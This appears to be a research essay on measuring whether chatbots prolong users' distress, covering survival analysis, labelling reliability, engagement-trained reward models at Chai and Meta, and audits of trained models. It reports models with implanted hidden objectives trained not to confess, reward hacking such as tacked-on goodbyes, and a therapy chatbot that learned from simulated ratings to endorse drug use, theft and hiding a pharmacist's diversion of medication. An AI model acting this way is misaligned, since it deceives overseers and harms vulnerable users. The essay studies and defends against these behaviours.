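Researchers can fix the rule before they compare chatbots, so that they don't choose one that gives a convenient result, and then repeat the analysis with other reasonable rules. Gong and colleagues tried several cut-offs when they compared how often sentiment changed in different sets of counselling conversations. The ranking of the sets stayed similar, though the gap between real and synthetic conversations narrowed when they dropped the neutral category.

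### From labels to the median time to relief

Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying the time until an event when some people drop out of view before it happens. Medical researchers use it for events such as death or relapse, and here the event is relief. Let n_t be the number of users who are still upset and still writing at turn *t*, and r_t the number of them who reach relief at that turn. The chance of relief at turn *t*, which statisticians call the hazard, is

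h_t = r_t / n_t.

The estimated share of users still upset after turn *t* is then

S_t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t).

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The median time to relief is the first turn at which S_t is 50% or less. Suppose 100 users start out upset:

| Turn | Upset and still writing | Reach relief | Leave upset | Chance of relief | Estimated share still upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
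| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 14 | 20% | 72% |
| 3 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 30% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 40.3% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median time to relief is four turns. The median for only the 47 users seen to reach relief is two, because it leaves out everyone who was still upset when last seen. The Kaplan–Meier method includes those users up to their last observed turn, then assumes they had the same chance of later relief as users who stayed in the conversation.

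Researchers can estimate the average prolongation effect by comparing the mean number of upset turns within a fixed window. In the example, this mean is 1 + 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.504, or about 3.1 of the first four turns. If the company randomly assigns users to two versions, the difference between the means estimates how much longer the average user stays upset with one version than with the other within that window, provided that users leaving doesn't bias either mean. The difference between medians is easier to explain but generally doesn't equal the difference between means.

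Measuring distress in turns can also give a different result from measuring it in minutes. A chatbot that asks short questions may need twelve turns to cover what another covers in four, without keeping the user upset for longer. Minutes are the better unit because the prolongation effect concerns time, although they also include any breaks the user takes from the conversation.

*EmoHarbor* (2026) also draws survival curves, but they show how long the conversation lasts rather than how long the distress lasts. Its simulated users could leave before the 15-turn limit and did so mainly when the support wasn't helping, so the researchers regarded an early exit as a failure by the chatbot. A chatbot that kept people talking by keeping them upset could look excellent on such a curve.

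### How far the labels can be trusted

The usual first check is whether different judges give the same message the same label. Percentage agreement can flatter them, because two judges who both call most messages distressed will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each judge labels 80% of messages as distressed. They would agree on 68% by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is only 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

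Gong and colleagues had three models from different companies label 705 messages from the peer-support chats. Kappa between each pair of models ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, and the resulting distress scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. The models agreed well, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

Comparisons with human labels give mixed results. The method in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* matched people's positive or negative labels about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese. Anthropic's classifier was right on 92.4% of film reviews but only 67.6% of tweets, where it had to choose between positive, negative and neutral. Neither test used conversations with distressed users. A model can also make more errors for some groups than for others. Gong and colleagues noticed that their model misclassified messages in African American Language in the Crisis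 Text Line conversations. It labelled one message about feeling alone as hopeful because the texter mentioned a son who understood.

Small labelling errors can cause large errors in measured duration. Suppose a user is upset for ten messages and the judge independently mislabels each one as calm with a probability of 10%. If a single calm message ends the episode, the measured episode has a 65% chance of ending too soon. If the rule requires two calm messages in a row, the chance falls to about 8%. However, the stricter rule can also make an episode look longer than it was, because the judge may mislabel a calm message as distressed after the user has recovered.

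Averaging scores from several judges makes them more reliable. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models infer the personality and coping style of simulated help-seekers from transcripts. On a reliability scale where 1 means that scores differ only because the help-seekers do, one judge reached 0.71 and the average of four reached 0.91. For reactance, a tendency to resist being told what to do, one judge reached only 0.49. Momentary distress is different from these traits, but it may be similarly hard to judge when people don't put it into words.

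The judges should also be different models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores of emotional support varied about fifteen times as much between judge models as between repeated runs of one judge. Averaging scores from several models reduces the effect of each model's quirks, but it can't remove an error they share, such as mistaking politeness for relief.

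The chatbot's own replies may cause judges to make the same error. Judges often see the preceding messages for context, and a warm reply might lead them to read the user's next message as calmer than it is. If two versions of the chatbot differ in warmth, this would bias the comparison between them. Researchers can check for this by hiding the chatbot's replies for a sample of messages and seeing whether the measured difference between versions remains.

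### What people write and what they feel

Even judges who agree perfectly with each other may be wrong about what the user felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. Kappa between the users' labels and the outsiders' ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human readers overall, but relief was among the hardest emotions for both. This is a problem for measuring how long distress lasts, because relief marks the end of an episode.

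The gap also appears in conversations with chatbots. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations in which 11 adults tagged changes in their own mood from a list of 20 emotions. It then scored 11 models on predicting those tags, using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted tags that were right and the share of true tags that the model found. Exact matches scored between 0.11 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect, and giving credit for near misses raised this only to between 0.23 and 0.28. Telling upset from calm should be easier than choosing one of 20 emotions, so a distress measure would probably do better than these figures suggest. With so few participants, the figures are also only a rough guide to users in general.

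Users' messages don't always show what they feel. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' reports of their own emotions in service chats with outside readers' labels, and found that readers sometimes labelled a message neutral when its author had felt annoyed. However, Phang and colleagues compared classifier results with survey answers for about 400 ChatGPT users, and found that those who considered the chatbot a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. The labels therefore carry some information about users, but a link between a person's general attitude and their conversations doesn't show that a label can identify when distress ends.

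A developer could test this by asking a random sample of users, partway through a conversation, how upset they feel. Comparing their answers with the labels, separately for each version, would show how often the labels are wrong and whether the error rate differs between versions. Errors that affect both versions equally usually make a real difference between them look smaller, but errors that affect only one can create an apparent difference where none exists.

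### When users stop confiding

Expressed distress can fall because a user has stopped confiding in the chatbot. Suppose a woman writes that she feels sick because her sister has gone quiet, and the chatbot answers with a stiff paragraph about communication styles. She replies, "ok. can you help me with an email". A judge labels this message neutral, and if the scoring rule counts neutral messages as relief, the distress episode is recorded as over. A colder chatbot could therefore appear to shorten distress.

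The bias can make the version that leaves more users upset look better. Suppose that after ten messages 60% of version A's users and 70% of version B's are still upset. If 90% of A's upset users say so but only 60% of B's do, the transcripts will show distress in 54% of A's users and 42% of B's.

Anthropic's method is open to this bias. The judge is instructed to rate a message neutral if it contains no clear sign of emotion, so moving from negative to neutral counts as a half-point improvement. Anthropic says the study captures "only expressed language in single conversations" and warns that users may describe a problem in upsetting terms first and discuss it more neutrally later. Scores could therefore rise slightly even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mood.

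Measuring distress only in the next message can make replies that encourage disclosure look harmful. At Crisis Text Line, texters' distress rose slightly on average after volunteers asked questions, which Gong and colleagues suggest may reflect continued disclosure. In the peer-support chats, the help-seeker's distress fell after 30% of questions and 48% of suggestions. Supporters probably ask most of their questions early, when people are still explaining what is wrong, so this difference doesn't show that suggestions work better. But a chatbot trained to lower distress in the next message could learn to stop asking questions.

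More disclosure isn't always helpful either. Psychologists call it rumination when someone goes over the same distress and its causes repeatedly without making progress, and co-rumination when two people do this together. A person working through a problem may sound just as sad, but something changes during the conversation, such as their explanation of what happened or their plans. For example, the woman is ruminating if she rereads old quarrels with her sister for the fifth time, but she is working through the problem if she realises that her sister's night shifts might explain the silence and decides to ring on Sunday.

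Emotion labels alone can't show why an episode of distress was long. Researchers could also label whether each message adds a fact, explanation or decision, and whether the chatbot's reply invited one. These labels could help explain the length, but they would need to be checked separately against human readers' judgments. Even many such additions wouldn't prove that the user felt better.

Users may stop mentioning distress while they still feel it, so analysts can treat a user's mood as unknown when her message is neutral, unless she says she feels better. This avoids counting silence as relief, but it leaves the user's mood unknown for more of each episode. Showing a short mood question to a random sample of users would fill some of these gaps.

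### When upset users leave

Censoring by departure is the loss of sight of a user's emotional state when the user stops writing. Suppose a company assigns 100 distressed users to version X and 100 to version Y. With X, 50 leave while still upset, and 40 of the other 50 grow calm. With Y, 10 leave upset, and 60 of the other 90 grow calm. Among those who stayed, X looks better, at 80% against 67%. But nobody knows what happened to those who left:

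| What happened to those who left upset | Calm in the end with X | Calm in the end with Y |
|---|---|---|
| All stayed upset | 40 | 60 |
| Half grew calm | 65 | 65 |
| All grew calm | 90 | 70 |

The true number of users who grow calm could thus be anywhere from 40 to 90 for X and from 60 to 70 for Y, so the logs aren't enough to rank the two versions. If a share *a* of X's leavers and a share *b* of Y's leavers grow calm, X helps more people only if 40 + 50*a* is greater than 60 + 10*b*, that is, if *a* is greater than 0.4 + 0.2*b*. Y is better if fewer than 40% of X's leavers grow calm, and X is better if more than 60% do. Between 40% and 60%, the answer also depends on how many of Y's leavers grow calm.

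Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups of 100 similar at the start, but the 50 who stayed with X may differ from the 90 who stayed with Y. Survival analysis doesn't solve it either. If the 50 who left X and the 10 who left Y did so at the beginning, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would give 80% for X and 67% for Y, because it assumes that people who left would have fared like those who stayed. That may be wrong, since people may leave because the chatbot is making them feel worse or because they have decided to ring a friend. The chatbot can also end the conversation itself. *DIAL* lists "premature wrap-up", such as closing a session just after someone has shared something sensitive, among the faults that can upset users.

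The way existing methods treat users who leave early can determine the result. Anthropic compared sentiment only in conversations with at least six user messages, which excludes anyone who left sooner. *EmoHarbor* counts early departure as the chatbot's failure, and a similar rule here would favour Y by 60 to 40. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* extends every simulated conversation by 40 turns, which prevents early departures in the simulation but means the test cannot show whether real users would have left.

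The most direct remedy is to ask the people who left. Suppose 40 of the 50 people who left X answer a message the next morning, and 12 of them say they had grown calm by bedtime. Of the 10 who left Y, 8 answer and 5 say they had grown calm by then. The total number who grew calm is then between 52 and 62 for X and between 65 and 67 for Y, so Y is better whatever happened to the people who didn't answer. This assumes that people remember accurately and that the survey asks about the same moment for both groups.

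Researchers can follow up soon after a session or days later. Phang and colleagues asked participants in a 28-day trial how they felt after each daily session, and Menzel and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure participants' breakup distress a week after their chatbot session. But people drop out of studies as well as conversations, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the 28-day trial completed it. If those who feel worst are the least likely to answer, a survey can reproduce the bias it was meant to remove.

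When follow-up is impossible, the honest approach is to report the whole range of possible results. Further assumptions can narrow that range. For example, if people who left recovered no more often than those who stayed, X's total would be between 40 and 80 and Y's between 60 and 67, so the ranges would still overlap. To get a clearer answer from logs, a company would have to defend a stronger assumption or reduce the number of people whose mood it never learns.

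A user's mood in their next session is also evidence of how long distress lasts, but it is available only for users who return, and mood may affect who does. Suppose half of those who left upset are still upset the next day, and that upset users return with probability 0.6 and calm users with probability 0.4, as in the earlier two-state example. Then 60% of those who return will be upset, compared with 50% of the whole group. If another version of the chatbot made calm users more likely to return, its next-day figures would improve even if just as many people were still upset. Next-session mood is therefore best used with a survey that includes people who stayed away. Analysts can use the survey to estimate how much the return rate depends on mood, then correct the figures for users who weren't surveyed.

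## Inspecting the preference data, the reward model and the trained weights

Without running any conversations, a developer can look for signs that training favours prolonging users' distress. It can examine which replies were preferred in the preference data, score pairs of replies with the reward model, and search the trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for traces of what the model learned. The data and scores help show whether the reward favours prolonging distress. The weights provide some evidence about what training changed, but not about how real users feel.

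Chai and Meta have both described training reward models on users' behaviour, but the signals they chose reward nearly opposite ways of handling a conversation.

### Chai's reward for getting an answer

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on what users did after the chatbot replied. The chatbot was small by current standards and meant for entertainment, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but they show what a reward for continued conversation can do.

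The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. It recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating. Under the simplest labelling rule, a reply was good (1) if the user wrote again and bad (0) if not, so every reply in a conversation except the last was labelled 1. In most of the experiments, the reward model saw only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words.

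Such labels are plentiful because users produce them without trying. Chai Research later reported that the app served over 70 million replies a day and that users rated only about 1% of them. The same traffic produced around 6 million labels a day for replies that ended a conversation.

In these experiments, Chai used the scores to select replies, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot generated several candidates, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. In randomised tests, this increased the average length of conversations by up to 70% and thirty-day retention by more than 30%. With four candidates, the largest increase in length that Irvine and colleagues report is about 51%. Choosing among sixteen added nearly 14%, and the two gains combined would come to roughly 70%.

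The reward that lengthened conversations most was not the one that brought most people back. In a thirty-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with having no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
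| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that cared only about retention would therefore have a commercial reason not to make continued conversation the only thing it rewards. But the tests did not measure mood, so they can't show whether users were happy or miserable during the longer conversations.

### How the rule labels an unhappy conversation

Suppose one user goes over a quarrel for forty turns and gives up, still upset, while another leaves relieved after six. Chai's simplest rule gives the first conversation 39 good labels and one bad one (97.5% good), and the second five good labels and one bad one (83% good). The first conversation supplies 39 of the 44 good labels.

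The single bad label in the helpful conversation may also fall on the reply that brought relief, because the user then had no reason to write again. If she writes "thank you, that helps" before leaving, that reply gets a good label and the chatbot's goodbye gets the bad one. Irvine and colleagues also tried labeling the last two replies as bad, which lengthened conversations further. Under that rule, the reply that brought relief gets a bad label even if she says thank you.

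The data contain one entry per reply, so long conversations carry more weight. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten or fewer messages and 1.2% had more than 500, so the longest 1.2% must have contained more messages than the shortest half. Many of these long conversations were probably role-play unrelated to distress, but one in which a user grew more distressed would get the same extra weight.

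These counts don't yet show that the reward model gives higher scores to replies that prolong distress. A distressed user might answer almost anything, so the model could learn only that such conversations continue, whichever reply the chatbot gives. Best-of-N selection compares candidate replies at the same point in the same conversation, so it favours dwelling on the problem only if the reward model scores a reply that does so above the other candidates.

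### Meta's reward for hearts

Training on hearts rewards something different, because Meta's users often leave a heart as a conversation ends. Hearts are rare, so Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with one to 10% in their training set of a million replies. The resulting reward model would score a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time.

The scores also predicted how users would react to whole versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues calculated an average score for each of ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and these averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. They suggest using the score to help decide which versions to release. However, they had not directly trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, and a score can become less reliable once training starts to exploit its weaknesses.

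When they did train on the score, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, which is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% respectively, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. "Bye! Sending Love!" was an extreme case of a wider tendency to close conversations. Chai's simplest rule would discourage it, since people often don't answer a goodbye.

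One of Meta's examples involves an unhappy user. The lower-scoring reply expresses sympathy and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The higher-scoring reply leaves out that question, adds that tough times are temporary and lists resources. Han and colleagues attribute the higher score to the missing question and the resources, but the replies differ in several ways, so the example can't show how much each difference contributed.

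However, a user who is still upset might leave a heart out of politeness when the chatbot says a kind goodbye. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users are more likely to bring emotional troubles. A reward for hearts may therefore shorten conversations without relieving users' distress.

### A matched-pair test

The most direct way to find out what a reward model favours is to have it score two replies to the same message, one that dwells on the problem and one that helps to resolve it. A researcher can do this as follows:

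1. Collect a few hundred messages from distressed users and a few hundred neutral ones, with the conversation that led up to each.
2. Write a dwelling reply and a resolving reply to each message, with the same length, warmth and number of questions.
3. Score both replies and calculate the gap, G = r(dwelling) − r(resolving).
4. Average the gaps for each group of messages and subtract the neutral average from the distressed one: D = G(distressed) − G(neutral).

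For the woman whose sister has gone quiet, both replies might begin "That sounds so painful." The dwelling reply then asks what she did to make her sister pull away, and the resolving reply asks whether she could ring on Sunday, when her sister isn't working nights. For a man choosing a colour for his kitchen, the dwelling reply might ask why he finds it so hard to decide, and the resolving reply might ask whether he could try the lighter colour on one wall.

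Suppose dwelling replies to distressed messages score 1.4 on average and resolving replies score 0.9, a gap of 0.5. For neutral messages, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, a gap of 0.2, so D is 0.3. If the dwelling replies were slightly longer in both groups and the reward model scores longer replies higher, length would add the same amount to each gap and cancel out in D. In a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, a gap of 0.5 means a 62% chance that an annotator would prefer the dwelling reply, and a gap of 0.2 means a 55% chance.

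The researcher needs to report both gaps as well as the difference, as three invented reward models show:

| Reward model | Gap on distressed messages | Gap on neutral messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

Model A scores the dwelling reply higher than the resolving reply, and by a larger margin when the user is upset. Model B scores the dwelling reply higher by the same margin for everyone, so its difference is zero, but training on it could still teach a chatbot to dwell on upset users' problems. Model C has the same positive difference as model A but scores the resolving reply higher even when the user is upset. If the pairs are well matched, the gap on distressed messages shows which reply the reward favours, and the difference shows whether the preference is specific to distress.

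Length cancels only if it affects both gaps equally. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each extra word. If the dwelling replies are 20 words longer for distressed messages but only 5 words longer for neutral ones, length alone produces a difference of 0.15, half of the 0.3 in the example. Researchers can match the lengths more closely or estimate the effect of length and subtract it.

Meta's heart model produces probabilities, which should be converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. Suppose the dwelling reply doubles the probability of a heart from 1% to 2% on neutral messages and from 2% to 4% on distressed ones. The gaps in probability are one and two percentage points, so the effect looks larger on distressed messages even though it is proportionally the same. The gaps in log-odds are nearly equal, at about 0.70 and 0.71.

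Before scoring, readers who don't know the purpose of the test should judge whether the dwelling replies really dwell and whether the resolving ones sound dismissive. Clinicians would be the best judges of some of the pairs, because a question about painful feelings can be good support. Several people should write the replies, so the result doesn't depend on one person's style. With 200 messages in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the gaps, the difference of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5. A few dozen pairs would therefore not be enough.

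Researchers should also confirm that the test can detect a known preference. They can train one reward model on labels that deliberately favour dwelling and another on labels that favour resolving, then check that the test distinguishes them. They should repeat the test with replies the chatbot generates, because the reward can only reinforce what the chatbot writes during training.

A developer who trains a chatbot on several rewards should test each one and then consider how training combines them. Meta used separate sets of prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so the helpfulness score did not directly offset the heart score on the same prompt. Training on all three still affected the same chatbot.

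Outsiders can try the test on Chai's models. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still listed the weights of ChaiML's *gpt2_large_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model* more than two years after the upload. The page for a larger version, ChaiML's *gpt2_xl_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model*, includes code for scoring candidate replies. The larger model's training examples came from a dataset of more than 50 million rows, which may no longer be available. A smaller dataset, Chai AI's *20231012_chai_prize_reward_model_data* (2023), has 49,600 rows.

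Both of these models were trained on a combination of continued conversation and requests for a different reply, so a positive result would not show which signal was responsible. The message and reply must also fit into 256 tokens. The test would show which replies an old entertainment app's reward models score highly, but not how the reward models behind today's assistants would score them, which usually only their developers can check.

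### Finding out what preference data reward

A matched-pair test finds only the preferences that researchers think to test. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to discover preferences from the data. The method converts each pair of replies into numerical descriptions of their content and takes the difference. A sparse autoencoder then finds recurring differences between replies. This network learns a list of 32 features and describes a typical pair with about four of them. A language model names each feature, and a further step tests whether the name predicts where the feature occurs.

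The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices. If *z* is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths, the probability that people prefer A is

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

A positive β means that people tend to choose replies with more of the feature, after adjustment for length. To study distress, researchers could label each user message *d* = 1 if the user is upset and *d* = 0 if not, and add a term δzd. The coefficient δ would measure how much stronger the preference is when the user is upset, much like the subtraction in the matched-pair test.

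Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets and found that preferences varied widely. In Community Alignment, replies with practical steps instead of abstract advice about mindset had a win rate 17 percentage points higher. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of annotators' choices, direct advice had a 7-point advantage over clarifying questions. But in data from Reddit, anecdotes and encouragement had a 10-point advantage over practical guidance. Practical steps and direct advice resemble the resolving reply in the matched-pair test, but encouragement isn't the same as dwelling. Most of the people choosing were annotators or forum readers, who weren't necessarily upset themselves.

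The method can reveal what a model can't learn from a dataset. If both replies in every pair end with a question, people's choices can't show whether they like such questions. Before paying anyone to compare replies to distressed users, a developer could check whether the data include both replies that dwell on the distress and replies that help resolve it.

The features achieve only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, so a preference for dwelling could be in the part they miss. Movva and colleagues also warn that a feature may predict choices without causing them. This matters less than usual here, because a reward model can learn from a misleading association just as well as from a real cause.

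Data on continued conversation or hearts are also difficult to use because they usually contain only one reply for each message. Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model could learn from single replies by randomly discarding one reply from each pair in an existing dataset. Accuracy at choosing the better reply fell by only about 3%. But because they discarded replies at random, the type of conversation could not predict the label. In real logs it can, for example if distressed people answer more often whatever the chatbot writes. The experiment therefore suggests that missing pairs do little harm, but it does not test the effect of this confounding.

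*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns people's choices into written principles, though Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own method. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* uses sparse autoencoders to find which features inside a reward model raise or lower its score. This could help explain a positive matched-pair result, for example by showing whether the score responds to the user's sadness or just to question marks.

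A developer that finds an unwanted preference can change the data. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, often preferred unsafe answers to refusals. When they reversed the labels on 1,000 such examples, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in overall performance. A developer could also reverse the labels on pairs in which the preferred reply keeps someone upset, but would first need a reliable way to identify them.

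### Users' ratings and a preference model at Anthropic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people reward conversations with "potential for disempowerment". These are conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, hand moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that depend on the users' own values. For example, the chatbot might confirm that someone is being persecuted or write complete messages for a user to send to a partner.

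Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the most common type of severe disempowerment potential. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Disempowerment differs from prolonged distress, since confirming a false suspicion could keep someone upset for weeks or make her feel better at once. But in both cases, people might approve of replies that may harm them.

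To study approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when the transcript contained signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, and many of these users expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

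Ratings may fall only once people notice the harm, so they may not reflect distress that lasts after the conversation. However, the study can't show that the questionable replies caused the high ratings, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who ask a chatbot to settle a personal conflict may just give a thumbs up more readily than people who ask it to fix code.

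Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another model label which replies were disempowering. They then used best-of-N selection to test whether the share of disempowering replies rose or fell as N increased.

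The method works because selection magnifies a consistent preference. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. Choosing the highest-scoring of four replies leaves the share at 50% if the score is unrelated to disempowerment. The share rises to about 94% if the model always scores disempowering replies higher, and falls to about 6% if it always scores them lower. Selecting with Anthropic's standard preference model changed the share little. The model did not reliably discourage disempowerment, but it also did not show the clear preference for it that the user ratings might suggest.

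The result applies to a preference model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. A model trained directly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI has used in training, could behave differently. Sharma and colleagues found their labelling model inconsistent, which could hide a small effect. Researchers could adapt the experiment to distress by labelling which replies dwell on the problem, then check whether the result agrees with the matched-pair test.

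### Searching a trained model

The trained chatbot may contain evidence of what it learned. Researchers have used auditing games to test methods for finding such evidence. In these games, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to discover it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in recipes, and trained it to act on these beliefs and hide them. Three of the four teams investigating the model discovered its hidden objective.

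*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to compare many methods. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour is "Emotional Bond", in which the model tries to make the user attached to it, and another is "Flattery". The investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

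Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

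Emotional bonding was one of the easier behaviours to find because it appeared in ordinary replies. This is encouraging, but a tendency to prolong distress could be much subtler. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberately implanted behaviours may leave clearer traces than those that develop more diffusely. The investigator also mistook one model's growing enthusiasm during conversations for flattery, and it might similarly mistake dwelling on a problem for empathy.

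A small increase in a common behaviour is also hard to notice from examples. Suppose user-signal training raised the share of dwelling replies from 30% to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 960 replies from the model before training and another 960 from the model after it. An investigator reading a few dozen replies would probably see only that the chatbot sometimes asks painful questions, as it did before.

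Comparing two checkpoints may therefore be more useful than searching one model for a secret. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to words before and after further training. In the model from the 2025 auditing game, the method picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", the programming language that one of the false beliefs was about. In a chatbot trained on user signals, researchers could look for words that became more likely specifically after messages from distressed users. A general increase in words such as "why" would be weaker evidence, since they also appear in helpful questions.

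Researchers can also reuse the matched pairs to calculate how likely each checkpoint is to write each reply, without generating new text. If the earlier checkpoint is half as likely to write the dwelling reply as the resolving one, and the later checkpoint is equally likely to write either, the odds of dwelling rather than resolving have doubled. Repeating this for neutral messages would show whether the change is specific to distress. Exact wording strongly affects these probabilities, so researchers would need several versions of each reply. The comparison would also reflect everything that changed in that round of training, not only the user signal.

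A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could test whether the chatbot represents how upset the user is. Such a representation would not be suspicious by itself, because a chatbot needs to recognise sadness to respond kindly. Researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether this changed how likely the chatbot was to dwell on the problem. Unless the effect had grown during training on the user signal, it would show only that the chatbot responds to distress.

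### When the model doesn't acquire the reward's preference

A reward model may favour dwelling replies without the chatbot learning to write many more of them. Developers often penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, as Han and colleagues did. In the standard mathematical version, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the chatbot's reply probabilities have moved. If training reaches the exact optimum, then

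new odds of dwelling over resolving = old odds × e^(G/β),

where G is the gap in reward between the two replies. Suppose the chatbot initially writes the dwelling reply 20% of the time and the resolving reply otherwise, and the gap is 0.5. With β = 0.5, the dwelling reply's share rises to about 40%. With β = 5, it rises only to about 22%.

Real training usually stops before the optimum and combines several rewards. The chatbot may also learn an easier way to raise its score, such as adding a cheerful goodbye. If it never writes a reply that dwells on the user's distress during training, the reward can't reinforce one. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* measures how closely what a model learned matches the feedback it was trained on. It uses probes to estimate the feedback implied by the trained model's internal activity, then compares that estimate with the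 real feedback.

In Chai's experiments, a reward model chose which replies users saw, and conversations became longer, but the chatbot's weights stayed the same. If the reward model favoured replies that prolonged distress, it could have affected users without the chatbot learning anything from it, and an audit of the chatbot's weights alone would have missed the problem.

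## Training experiments that vary the reward

A developer can test whether a user signal taught a chatbot to prolong distress by training two copies of the model from the same checkpoint and leaving the signal out of one copy's reward. Researchers call this an ablation. Both copies train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, so any difference between them comes from the signal or from chance. Repeating both runs with new random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples, shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

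An earlier checkpoint can't replace the twin trained without the return signal. For example, the share of replies that dwell on a distressed user's problem could rise from 30% to 38% during training. If it also reaches 36% in the twin, the signal accounts for only 2 of the 8 points.

Most of these experiments use language models to simulate users, because repeatedly training a chatbot on distressed people would be slow and might hurt them. The results show what a chatbot can learn from a reward if real users behave like the simulated ones.

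### Training a therapy chatbot on simulated ratings

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether harmful behaviour would emerge. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety and that is now far behind current ones. In the setting closest to emotional support, the chatbot acted as a therapist. It received notes on a user's age, job, history and character, along with one message about a problem such as gambling, anger, smoking or social isolation. It wrote a single reply, and another Llama-3 model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated it from 1 to 10.

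The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, or ten of each in a batch of 160. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely. KTO needs only one rated reply per message, so it suits feedback from ordinary users, who usually see and rate only one. The updated chatbot then answered new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

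Before training, the chatbot behaved safely in almost all the therapy conversations. When simulated users gave high ratings to replies that approved of what they wanted to do, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. One user, a pharmacist who gambled, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and suggested how to hide it.

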